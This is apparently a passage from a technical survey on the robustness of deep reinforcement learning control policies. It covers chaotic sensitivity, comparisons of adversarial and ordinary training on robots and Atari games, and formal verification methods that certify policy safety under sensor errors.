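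Dreamer V3's exponent for the walking task was 0.1614 per step. A gap therefore grows by about 17.5% per step, and one of 0.0001 reaches 1 after

ln(10,000) / 0.1614 ≈ 57 steps

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a single tiny error early on makes most of the episode unpredictable.

A policy can perform well even when its motion is unpredictable. Two walkers can be out of step and both walk well, and Dreamer V3 earned 978.6 out of 1,000 for balancing the pole despite a positive exponent. Young and Pugeault therefore also measured how fast the rewards separated. With all three methods, small differences in reward died out in the point-mass and pole tasks but grew in the four walker and cheetah tasks. One SAC policy usually walked well, but a single change to the starting state could greatly reduce its total reward, depending on the size of the change.

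Discounting does not remove the problem, because with γ = 0.99 a reward loses only 1% of its weight per step, while the gap in the walking task grows by 17.5%. Young and Pugeault cite a theorem of Wang, Herbert and Gao that when λ exceeds −ln γ (about 0.01 here), the return can be a fractal function of the policy's parameters. A tiny change to the parameters can then change the return greatly, which makes the flat optima of the previous section hard to find.

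### Training for a slower rate of growth

To reduce the exponent, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. The learned model is partly random, so it can predict different futures from the same starting point. The program works as follows:

1. Predict three futures over a short horizon (15 steps in Dreamer V3's settings).
2. At each step, measure the variance of the predicted states and of the model's internal representation across the three futures.
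3. Add these variances to the loss that trains the policy.

The policy thus learns to prefer actions that keep the predicted futures close together. The penalty needs neither an attacker nor a disturbance set, and it adds no component outside the policy, so any robustness it produces is intrinsic. But it depends on the accuracy of the learned model, as Young and Pugeault acknowledge.

The table gives the average return and exponent with and without the penalty. The last column, calculated from the exponents, shows how long a gap of 0.0001 would take to reach 1.

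| Task | Return, without → with penalty | Exponent, without → with penalty | Steps until the gap reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 → 880.5 | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 283 → never |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 → 970.5 | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 → 399 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 → 866.4 | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 → 392 |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 → 961.6 | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 → 141 |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 → 950.7 | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 → 66 |
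| Walker Run | 646.3 → 698.4 | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 → 83 |
| Cheetah Run | 737.7 → 675.2 | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 → 325 |

The exponent fell in six tasks and rose in Cartpole Swingup. It became negative only in Pointmass, so the other six systems were still chaotic. In Walker Walk, the penalty delayed the separation by only nine steps. With three policies per task, some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The effect on return ranged from a gain of 11% in Cartpole Swingup to a loss of 8% in Cheetah Run.

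Young and Pugeault then added Gaussian noise to every observation in six of the tasks, with a standard deviation of up to 1. The penalty clearly improved the return in four tasks and made little difference in Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. The changes in return did not match the changes in the exponent. In Walker Stand, the exponent fell by 61% but the return under noise hardly changed, whereas in Cartpole Swingup the return under noise improved even though the exponent had risen. The exponent describes the effect of one tiny disturbance, while the noise test applied a much larger one at every step. Assessing how a policy copes with noisy sensors would therefore require testing it with that noise.

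### Comparing ordinary training methods

If some standard training method reliably gave robust policies, developers could get intrinsic robustness just by choosing it. Liu and colleagues looked for such a method in a comparison first presented at a 2022 workshop. The full version covers PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, with six training runs for each method on each robot and 100 episodes per run.

The simple offsets that opposed the sign of each observation or action did more damage than those that followed it or varied at random. SAC and TD3 lost the least return, while DDPG lost the most. Without the four-legged Ant robot, whose results were unusually extreme, TRPO was the most vulnerable.

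The ranking changed when the attacks used the policy's gradients. SAC did very badly under an attack that chose harmful changes to its actions, even small ones. DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive to gradient attacks on observations. No method was robust to every attack, and testing only simple offsets would have made SAC look safer than it was.

Liu and colleagues suggest that SAC and TD3 did well against simple offsets because both use two value networks to avoid overestimating returns and add some randomness during training (SAC through its entropy bonus, TD3 through noise on the actions in its value targets). They did not test this explanation. SAC's collapse does not contradict the maximum-entropy theorem, which covers changed dynamics only when the policy is trained on the pessimistic reward. Here, SAC was trained on the ordinary reward.

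The harm depended on the kind of disturbance as well as its size. On HalfCheetah, false observations did most of their harm when the offset was below 10% of its reference value, and larger offsets added little. Disturbed actions did little harm at small offsets, but the harm kept growing as the offset increased. Testing at only one size could therefore be misleading about which disturbance is more dangerous.

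Some attacks on the Ant even raised the return. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had not reached the best policy. If so, a drop in return does not measure robustness alone.

### When ordinary policies outlast adversarially trained ones

Korkmaz compared ordinary and adversarial training in Atari games, using disturbances that do not depend on the policy. She changed the picture's brightness and contrast, blurred it, rotated it, shifted it by a pixel or two, altered its perspective, or added compression artefacts. The ordinary policies were trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of values. The adversarially trained policies came from RADIAL and SA-DDQN, the double-DQN version of the SA-Reg approach. She averaged the results over ten runs.

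To compare games with different scores, Korkmaz defined the impact of a disturbance as

I = (normal score − disturbed score) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse.

The ordinary policies were very fragile. In BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997 and shifting it by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985, about the same as a strong attack computed from the policy's own network (0.982). In JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.913, about twice that of the same attack (0.451).

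Korkmaz then varied the size of some disturbances. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255, made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but barely affected the ordinary one. She also found ordinary policies more robust over a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. She concluded that ordinary training produces more robust policies than the leading adversarial methods.

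Her results at fixed settings do not support so general a claim. These are the impacts on each policy:

| Disturbance | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.962 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
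| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.0 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Nearly every policy collapsed, and the ordinary policy had the lowest impact in only four of the twelve comparisons, each time by a small margin. The largest difference was in favour of adversarial training. Blur ruined the ordinary BankHeist policy but barely affected SA-DDQN. Most of the other comparisons are not very informative, because the settings were strong enough to ruin the ordinary policy. In both games, for example, the brightness setting added 40 to every pixel and raised the contrast.

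The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that training against small changes to individual pixels does not ensure robustness to other changes in the picture, and can make a policy more sensitive to some of them. Robustness within ε therefore does not imply robustness in general. But ordinary policies that collapse after a rotation of 1.4 degrees are not robust either, and they give little support to the idea that ordinary training produces intrinsic robustness by itself.

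The brightness result may not apply to every adversarially trained policy. In experiments by Li and colleagues, RADIAL kept its maximum score in Pong when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 5/255. That attacker could add 5 to every pixel, so this change alone is unlikely to ruin the same policy.

One possible explanation is the spatial frequency of a disturbance, meaning how finely it varies across the picture. Attacks computed from a network mainly add fine patterns, while a change in brightness affects the whole picture. Korkmaz argues that training against fine patterns leaves a policy more vulnerable to broad changes, and her earlier *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) also links adversarial training to greater sensitivity at low frequencies. This explanation fits SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, which alters fine detail, but not its collapse under compression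 artefacts, which also affect fine detail.

*Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, an earlier workshop paper, reported that adversarially trained policies were more sensitive to natural changes in Atari games. It presents an early version of the same finding, so it adds no independent confirmation.

In a follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) examined where in the picture a policy is most sensitive. At each frame, her method computes the gradient that shows which small change to the picture would most quickly reduce the policy's preference for its current action. It then combines the gradients from ten episodes to find the direction they have most in common.

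SA-DDQN policies still had such directions. Their sensitive areas were more concentrated than those of ordinary policies and in different parts of the picture. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied much more from frame to frame. The comparison used standardised gradients, so it shows that SA-DDQN's sensitivity was more uneven, but not that it was higher on average. This unevenness matters because an attacker can wait for a sensitive moment, and an average over many frames can hide such moments.

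### A wider comparison

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) presents the broadest comparison so far. The library contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones, and the experiments cover 273 combinations of task and disturbance. The robust algorithms include adversarial training, domain randomisation (varying the simulator's physical properties during training), and methods that learn only from recorded data.

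The main experiment compared 14 robust algorithms with the 6 standard ones under 220 disturbances in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times using its usual procedure, then froze the policies and tested each one for 20 episodes per disturbance. They rescaled the returns so that 0 roughly matches a random policy and 100 an expert or another reference policy.

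They also sorted the disturbances into four levels. For three simulated robots, the mildest level changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level, but only 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew.

Part of the advantage came from the underlying learning algorithms. A robust method built on a strong standard algorithm will beat the average standard algorithm even if its robust component does nothing. Chen and colleagues checked this by also comparing methods with the specific algorithm they were built on:

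| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, altered environments | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Recorded data, altered learning | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Recorded data, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Recorded data, generated futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

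Online methods, which keep interacting with the environment during training, still showed gains in the fairer comparison, but these were smaller by about a third or more. For two of the three types of method that learn from recorded data, the evidence is consistent with no gain.

Training conditions also favoured some robust methods. ATLA, which trains the policy against a learned attacker, trained on about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO trained on 2 million. For the three robots, domain randomisation varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training, so the mildest tests fell within its training range.

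The 220 disturbances in the main experiment changed gravity, body shape, friction, motor or engine power and wind, or interfered with the actions. None altered the observations, so the 10.3-point advantage is not evidence about false sensor readings, the danger in the aircraft example. Nor does it contradict Korkmaz's results, which concern altered pictures. The library contains neither the flat-optimum training of Lee and Yoon nor the Lipschitz networks of Nie and colleagues, so the comparison does not show whether those more intrinsic methods would do as well.

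### Choosing the strength of the attack

A policy that is robust to disturbances of one size may not be robust to larger or smaller disturbances of the same kind. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) shows this with policies trained against attacks of constant strength. Each policy did well against attacks of about the strength it had trained on, but worse against much weaker or stronger ones.

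These training attacks always moved the observation by exactly the chosen distance η, so the policy could adapt to errors of that size without learning to handle smaller ones. That could explain why it failed under weaker attacks, even though in theory reducing ε can only raise a policy's worst-case return. To train against every reading within ε, developers need to include small errors as well as the largest.

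The paper's solution is to change the strength of the attack according to the situation. In the paper's example, an attacker can distort the observations heavily in open ground without making the task impossible, but the same distortion on a narrow bridge may make crossing impossible.

A reward-preserving attack must leave a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case value and the nominal value within reach:

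Q under attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_nominal − Q_worst)

Each Q here is the value of the best policy under those conditions. If the nominal value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α = 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 68. With α = 0 there is no such limit, and with α = 1 the attack must not reduce the achievable value at all.

The fraction also determines how cautious the policy becomes. A policy switches to a safer action when the gain in worst-case value exceeds roughly α/(1−α) times the loss in nominal value. This threshold is 1.5 times the loss with α = 0.6 and about 0.43 times the loss with α = 0.3. In a small grid world, a policy trained against the full worst case was so cautious that it never went to the goal, while one trained with α = 0.3 reached it.

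The exact values are unknown for a neural network, so a second network estimates the return that would follow from each attack strength. At each step, the program tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that leaves enough return. It then draws the actual strength at random, mostly below that limit. The estimates come from a slightly older copy of the policy, so the method cannot strictly guarantee that the required fraction of the return remains available.

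The experiments used only HalfCheetah and only attacks on observations. Each run trained a SAC policy normally for 20 million steps, then against attacks for another 30 million, with three runs per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across the tested strengths, and 0.6 worked best. Under the main attack, the policy with α = 0.6 did better than those trained with constant or random strengths, with and without disturbance. Under other attacks, some specialised policies were slightly better at particular strengths but worse at others.

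This is good evidence that adversarial training doesn't have to fit a policy to a single ε. But the method is still adversarial training, and the evidence that it broadens robustness covers only one kind of disturbance on one robot. The test attacks followed a gradient or a random direction at each step, so a learned attacker that plans over many steps might do more damage.

### Several kinds of disturbance

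An aircraft may have a wrong bearing reading, a pilot who reacts late and an unexpected wind at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested each source of disturbance separately on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to see whether one method could handle such different problems. The disturbances included sensor noise, gradient attacks on observations, altered actions, weaker motors, pushes and delays of a few milliseconds.

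Among the online methods, no single one was best at everything:

- Domain randomisation with SAC did best against changed dynamics and delayed actions or observations.
- ATLA-SA did best against disturbed observations and disturbed actions. It combines ATLA's learned attacker with the SA-Reg penalty and a memory of the last 100 steps.

Each method therefore helped with a kind of disturbance it was not designed for, so robustness can transfer to some extent. But the methods did not reliably do best against the disturbances they were designed for. The rankings come from one robot and could differ on another.

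Chen and colleagues also tested ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest method that learns from recorded data, under several disturbances at once. In one test, Hopper had altered friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, and noisy and delayed actions. In the other, a robot arm had to push an object under altered physics, noisy sensors, irregular timing and a displaced goal. Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores, and the combined disturbances always did more harm than any single one.

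The failure on Hopper is more informative than the one in the robot-arm test. Hopper's mass varied by less than 20%, and its actions arrived only one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) late. Delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. In the robot-arm test, link masses ranged from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and joint damping reached 1,800 times normal. Few controllers would work across such a range, so that result is weak evidence against these two methods.

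So far, no method in these studies has held up well against every kind of disturbance. SAC resisted simple offsets but not gradient attacks on its actions. SA-DDQN resisted blur in one game but failed when the picture was rotated. ATLA-SA handled disturbed observations and actions better than competing methods but failed when several moderate disturbances were combined. Testing a policy against each disturbance separately therefore doesn't show that it can handle them together.

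Distance between readings also poorly predicts which disturbances will be harmful. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy trained on demonstrations to insert a mouse battery. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of normal. A brightness change altered the images seven times as much and did almost no harm. SA-DDQN had shown the opposite pattern in Korkmaz's BankHeist experiments, where blur was harmless but a change in brightness and contrast wiped out most of the score. The same ε can therefore be trivial for one policy and disastrous for another.

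### From simulation to physical systems

Simulation is well suited to comparing methods because researchers can give every policy the same task and disturbance, repeat the test thousands of times and let the robot fall without hurting anyone. They can also search for combinations of disturbances that would be too dangerous to try on a real machine. If a policy fails in simulation under errors smaller than those of its real sensor, and the simulator represents that part of the system well, the developer has a strong reason not to use the policy.

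Good performance in simulation is harder to interpret. A simulator includes only the faults that someone put into it, so a policy that succeeds there may still fail when a sensor freezes or a motor overheats. Simulation results also don't measure how often each fault happens in the real world. Chen and colleagues describe the mismatch between simulators and hardware as a longstanding problem in robotics, which developers try to reduce by randomising the physics, modelling motors and delays, or adapting the policy during operation.

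Measurements from real hardware can make the tests more relevant. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues took the delay and the noise in the commands from logs of the physical robot. The delay was 83 milliseconds and the noise was 0.020 radians. Both were at the second of the four levels tested, so the experiments included conditions worse than those measured. But the policy's performance was still measured in a simulator, and the logs cannot include faults that had not yet occurred.

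The number of test episodes also limits what a result can establish. If a policy never fails in 20 episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in a million episodes would take about 3 million episodes without a failure. A fast simulator can run that many, but the result applies to the real system only if conditions occur as often in simulation as they do in operation.

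Simulated experiments may also exaggerate fragility. Young and Pugeault trained their policies in simulators with no randomness, and Korkmaz's ordinary policies learned from game images in which the lighting never changed and the camera never moved. Developers of physical robots often vary such conditions in training, so their policies may cope better. But chaotic behaviour could be a bigger problem on real hardware. Engineers cannot restart a physical robot in exactly the same state, so they could not replicate a failed test to find out what went wrong.

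Measuring return alone can miss the most important harms. In another of Chen and colleagues' simulations, a robot arm had to open a drawer without putting too much strain on its joint limits. A PPO policy trained with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes under disturbance but exceeded the strain limit in every one. A policy trained with SPiDR, which also penalises uncertain safety outcomes during training, had the same success rate but still exceeded the limit in 16% of episodes. Comparing the policies only on return or task success would have missed this difference.

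## What formal verification can prove about a finished policy

Testing covers only the inputs someone tries, whereas formal verification proves that a policy has some property for every input in a stated set. Verification can therefore find failures that even long tests miss. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained 25 policies to cross a grid without hitting obstacles and ran each one for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions, with no collisions. A verification program then found that every policy would, for some inputs, move straight into an obstacle that its own sensors had detected.

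### Pushing a set of readings through a network

The simplest verifiers use interval bound propagation, the method behind some of the training penalties described earlier. The following network is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are x, between 0.9 and 1.1, and y, between 0.3 and 0.5. The first layer computes

u = max(0, x + y) and v = max(0, x − y)

and the second computes

p = max(0, (u + v)/2) and q = max(0, (u − v)/2)

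The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is a ReLU, which most of the networks in this section use. The policy turns right if p is larger than q, and left otherwise. Interval arithmetic gives these ranges:

1. u lies between 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6.
2. v lies between 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8.
3. p lies between (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8 and (1.6 + 0.8)/2 = 1.2.
4. q lies between (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2 and (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6.

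The smallest possible p is above the largest possible q, so the policy turns right for every reading in the set.

These ranges are wider than they need to be. Here p always equals x, so it really lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The calculation combined the lowest u, which requires y = 0.3, with the lowest v, which requires y = 0.5. Such errors build up with depth. If the network repeats the same two layers, its output stays the same, but the calculated ranges double in width:

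| Layers | Range of p | Range of q | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 | No |

With four layers the proof fails, although the policy still always turns right.

One remedy is to split the input set, as Corsi and colleagues' program ProVe does. Cutting both input ranges in half gives four smaller boxes, and the four-layer proof succeeds on each. In the hardest box, where x is between 0.9 and 1.0 and y is between 0.4 and 0.5, p is at least 0.75 and q is at most 0.65. But the number of boxes grows quickly. Cutting each of seven input ranges into quarters gives 16,384 boxes.

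Another remedy is to track where each range came from. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes, which describe a set by its centre and a list of directions, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the example, x = 1 + 0.1a and y = 0.4 + 0.1b, so u = 1.4 + 0.1a + 0.1b and v = 0.6 + 0.1a − 0.1b. Their average is 1 + 0.1a because the terms in b cancel, so the range of p is exact however often the layers repeat.

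This works perfectly only because no ReLU input in the example crosses zero. If one does, the program must enclose the bent function between straight lines. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses two parallel lines. For an input z between −1 and 1, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. The lower line allows an output of −0.5, which a ReLU can never produce. The bounds also loosen as ε grows, because larger disturbances push more units across zero and move the lines further apart.

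Exact methods avoid this by examining both sides of the bend for every such unit, but 50 units can have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Corsi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case. Many tools therefore use loose bounds, which means they may fail to prove a true property, though any proof they do produce is valid.

### Four claims of rising strength

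Researchers use the word "certified" for quite different claims about a policy whose readings may be wrong by up to ε:

- Unchanged action: in a given state, no allowed reading changes the policy's choice.
- Return floor: no sequence of allowed readings brings the return below a stated value.
- Safety for a limited time: no such sequence leads to an unsafe state within T steps.
- Safety without a time limit: no such sequence ever leads to an unsafe state.

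Wu (not the Wu cited earlier), Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) point out in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* that previous certificates based on randomised smoothing guaranteed only that a policy's actions would stay unchanged or that its return would not fall below a given level.

A policy can be unsafe even when sensor errors leave most of its decisions unchanged. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to brake. It needs 40 metres to stop. The policy brakes when the measured distance is 42 metres or less, so with accurate readings the car stops 2 metres short. If the reading can be wrong by up to 5 metres, no such error changes the decision from 200 metres down to 48, and a verifier can certify 77 decisions in a row. But if the reading is 5 metres too long at each of the next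 five decisions, the car does not brake until it is 36 metres away, and it hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second.

If a verifier could certify every decision along a safe run as stable, the disturbed run would be identical and therefore safe. But a policy can still be wrong when its decisions are provably stable. One that waits until 30 metres crashes even without a disturbance.

A proven lower bound on a policy's return rules out collisions only if the penalty for a collision is large enough. If a safe run can score 100 and a collision subtracts 50, a policy with a lower bound of 40 could still collide. When outcomes are random, a lower bound on the expected return can limit how often collisions happen, but it may not rule them out.

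Proving safety without a time limit sounds hopeless, but sometimes a single step is enough. The previous section described a system s′ = 2s + a with the policy a = −1.8s and a sensor error of up to 0.01. If s starts within 0.1 of the target, the next state is within

0.2 × 0.1 + 1.8 × 0.01 = 0.038

This is inside the range where s started, so the same calculation applies at every later step, and s never leaves that range. A set that the system cannot leave is called an invariant set. Finding one is much harder when a neural network controls a complicated machine.

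### What checks of single decisions prove

Corsi and colleagues' grid world is simple enough that checking single decisions can prove a policy will never collide with an obstacle. The agent has four sensors that detect obstacles next to it, and each move has a certain outcome, so it can collide only by moving towards an obstacle it has detected. It is therefore enough to check that the policy never makes such a move, whatever the input.

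ProVe divides the input space into boxes and adds up the sizes of those in which the policy breaks the rule. This total, as a percentage of the whole space, is the Adversarial Rate. The policies in the grid world had rates between 0.05% and 0.09%. When Corsi and colleagues started the policies close to the unsafe inputs, the collision rate rose from zero to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

The analysis was repeated on a simulated wheeled robot that steers by 15 distance readings. Here the rules covered only some of the possible collisions. Policies trained with PPO collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary tests, but in 17% to 23% of tests that started near unsafe inputs. The Adversarial Rate was between 0.8% and 2.8%.

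The unsafe inputs also differed between policies. Four other robot policies collided only 1% to 3% of the time when they started near the first policy's unsafe inputs. In the grid world, the unsafe regions moved even during the last stages of a single training run, so a developer who retrains a policy has to verify it again.

The Adversarial Rate is not the probability of an accident. If a policy encountered all inputs equally often, a rate of 0.05% would produce dozens of unsafe actions in 120,000. These policies produced none, presumably because they rarely came near the unsafe inputs. A faulty sensor or an attacker could still produce those inputs.

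Christensen and colleagues instead check single decisions by comparing the aircraft network with the original table at every grid point, to find which corrections their Safety Net must store. This needs no bounds, because the grid is finite. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units. With the corrections included, the horizontal system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table, and the vertical one more than ten times smaller.

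Checking grid points does not cover the readings between them. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety-net study that covered continuous regions by verifying 304,000 boxes. But that study fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with no time left until loss of vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues also include encounters with time remaining, though their horizontal system still uses fixed speeds.

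Both studies prove that the compressed system matches its table, which can serve as evidence for an approval body. They don't prove that the system tolerates a wrong reading. If the bearing is off by three degrees, the system returns the table's advisory for the wrong bearing.

Everett and colleagues use bounds to choose a better action during operation. They argue that warning that a decision is sensitive is not enough, because a robot still has to act. Their method, CARRL (certified adversarial robustness for deep reinforcement learning), takes an ordinary DQN, calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value across all true states within ε of the reading, and picks the action with the highest lower bound. If one action has a value of 0.9 that could fall to 0.2, and another has a value of 0.7 that could fall to 0.5, DQN picks the first and CARRL picks the second.

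In a task where a cart has to balance a pole for 200 steps, an attack of size 0.075 cut the ordinary DQN's average from 200 steps to 105. CARRL with an allowance of 0.1 restored it to 200. In a simulated robot that had to avoid a moving pedestrian, the allowance reduced collisions, but the reward fell sharply when the allowance was above about 0.2 metres. At 2 metres, the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. The extra calculation was fast, increasing the average decision time from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds.

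CARRL also bounds how much worse its action could be than the best action for the unknown true state. This certificate holds only if the network has learned the correct Q-values, which training cannot ensure. Q-values are also defined for good decisions from the next step onwards, but a lasting attack could falsify the next reading too, so the certificate does not guarantee a minimum return under continued attack. Because CARRL needs an ε during operation and adds a calculation between the network and the action, the robustness it provides is not clearly intrinsic.

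### Proofs about whole runs

To prove safety over several steps, a verifier has to follow what each possible action would lead to. Wu and colleagues do this for simulated cars that drive from camera-like images. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles, and another chooses the action. For a given ε, the program works as follows:

1. Start from a known state and calculate every action that some allowed image could cause.
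2. Simulate each of these actions and repeat the calculation in the state it leads to.
3. If any branch reaches an unsafe state within T steps, reject this ε. Otherwise, certify it and try a larger one.

A state is unsafe if the car collides or comes within one unit of distance of another vehicle. With five actions, the full tree would contain about 30 billion sequences at 15 steps. But most images allow only one or two actions, so the program explored less than 0.001% of that tree.

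Ordinary policies earned high rewards but received no meaningful safety certificate. Policies that Wu and colleagues trained against gradient attacks also received no meaningful certificate. Training with calculated bounds worked better, and the most consistent method combined RADIAL's penalty with a penalty on errors in the estimated positions.

When actions are continuous, a finite tree cannot list them all, so reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in at each moment. Wendl and colleagues do this with CORA, a verification toolbox that accounts for both the network and the equations of motion. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, the run is safe up to the time limit. The same sets also give a lower bound on the return, which the program calculates by assuming the worst state in the set at each moment and adding up the resulting rewards.

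These methods check whether a policy tolerates a disturbance of a given size. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how inaccurate a sensor can become before the policy's expected return falls too far. It measures inaccuracy by how much the probability of each reading shifts from its assumed value.

Suppose a sensor reports the correct side of an approaching aircraft with probability 0.95. A correct turn gives a reward of 0 and a wrong one gives −100, so the expected return is −5. If the lowest acceptable expected return is −15, the sensor's accuracy can fall to 0.85, so the largest tolerable deviation is 0.10.

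With many decisions, finding the limit requires a search. A larger deviation can only lower the worst-case return, so the program can repeatedly halve the interval that contains the limit. Halving it 24 times locates the limit to within 10⁻⁷.

Kraske and colleagues consider two kinds of deviation. A fixed deviation has the same error rates throughout, like a badly calibrated sensor. A history-dependent deviation may change with the policy's memory. In their example of a planetary rover, mistaking angular sand for smooth sand is harmful after one earlier reading but helpful after another. A fixed deviation causes the mistake in both cases, while a history-dependent one can cause it only when it is harmful. The tolerance for history-dependent deviations is therefore never higher than for fixed ones, and it is also easier to calculate. The method handles problems with tens of thousands of states.

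This analysis suits the idea of intrinsic robustness because it measures a finished policy's tolerance regardless of how the policy was trained. It requires the policy to have a finite memory and the other parts of the model to be correct. It also excludes any reading to which the original model gives zero probability, so it cannot show what happens when a sensor produces a reading its designers thought impossible. Its floor applies to the average return, so a policy that meets it can still fail in some runs. In the aircraft example, an expected return of −15 means a wrong turn 15% of the time.

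### When training aims at the certificate

Wendl and colleagues train policies to be easier to verify. At each training step, their program represents the whole set of allowed readings as a zonotope and passes it through the policy to calculate the set of possible actions. The loss penalizes the width of that set. A narrower set makes the policy less sensitive and keeps the later reachability calculation from loosening as quickly.

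Wendl and colleagues tested this on four control tasks: steering to a goal, balancing a pendulum, and flying a quadrotor in one and two dimensions. They could verify the resulting policies for disturbances up to nine times larger than they could for ordinarily trained policies. Policies trained against attacks did better under the same kind of attack, but their verified returns were no better than those of ordinarily trained policies.

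Set-based training also saved a great deal of verification time. The table gives the seconds that four toolboxes needed for the navigation task:

| Toolbox | Ordinary policy | Set-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | 4 |
| NNV | Could not verify | 1,903 |

The main version took about 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as an ordinary policy. It was also more cautious. On the one-dimensional quadrotor task, it reached the goal more slowly, and its verified return was lower when disturbances were small.

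Such a certificate proves a property that the policy has without any outside component. It does not establish intrinsic robustness, however, because training used a stated disturbance set, which is adversarial training in the broad sense under the working definition. The certificate cannot show that a policy would be robust without such training.

It is also hard to tell how much of the ninefold gain is real robustness and how much comes from tighter bounds. A policy's true worst-case return lies between the verified floor and the lowest return that any attack has produced. If the floor is 40 and the strongest attack lowers the return to 45, the true value is nearly known, but if the floor is −100 and the strongest attack lowers the return to 30, the policy could be robust or fragile. The version of CAR-DQN discussed earlier, for example, scored well under attack even though the bounds certified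 none of its frames. Poor verified returns therefore do not prove that attack-trained policies are fragile.

Wendl and colleagues have some evidence that the gain is partly real. On Hopper, where no toolbox can calculate a lower bound, set-based policies were more robust in tests against random noise and an attack designed to change the action as much as possible.

The ordinary navigation policy provides more direct evidence about intrinsic robustness, because two toolboxes verified it even though it was trained without a disturbance set. Ordinary training can therefore produce a provably robust policy, at least for one simple task and the disturbance size in that comparison. A certificate for an ordinary policy is strong evidence of intrinsic robustness within the stated set, but a failed proof does not show that the policy lacks it.

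### Limits, and how verification researchers answer them

The policies in these proofs are small. Wendl and colleagues use two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and Everett and colleagues' pedestrian network has two layers of 64. For the video game Pong, which needs a larger network, Everett and colleagues avoided bounds by running the network on every possible position of the ball. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification tools for aircraft in which no tool was both complete (always able to reach an answer) and scalable.

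Defenders of verification can reply that many control tasks do not need large networks. Corsi and colleagues also found that smaller networks were safer. In the robot task, the average Adversarial Rate rose from 1.7% with two layers of 32 units to 4.6% with six layers of 256. The timings in the table also show that training can make the same network much easier to verify. Neither reply helps with a policy that needs a large network to interpret camera images.

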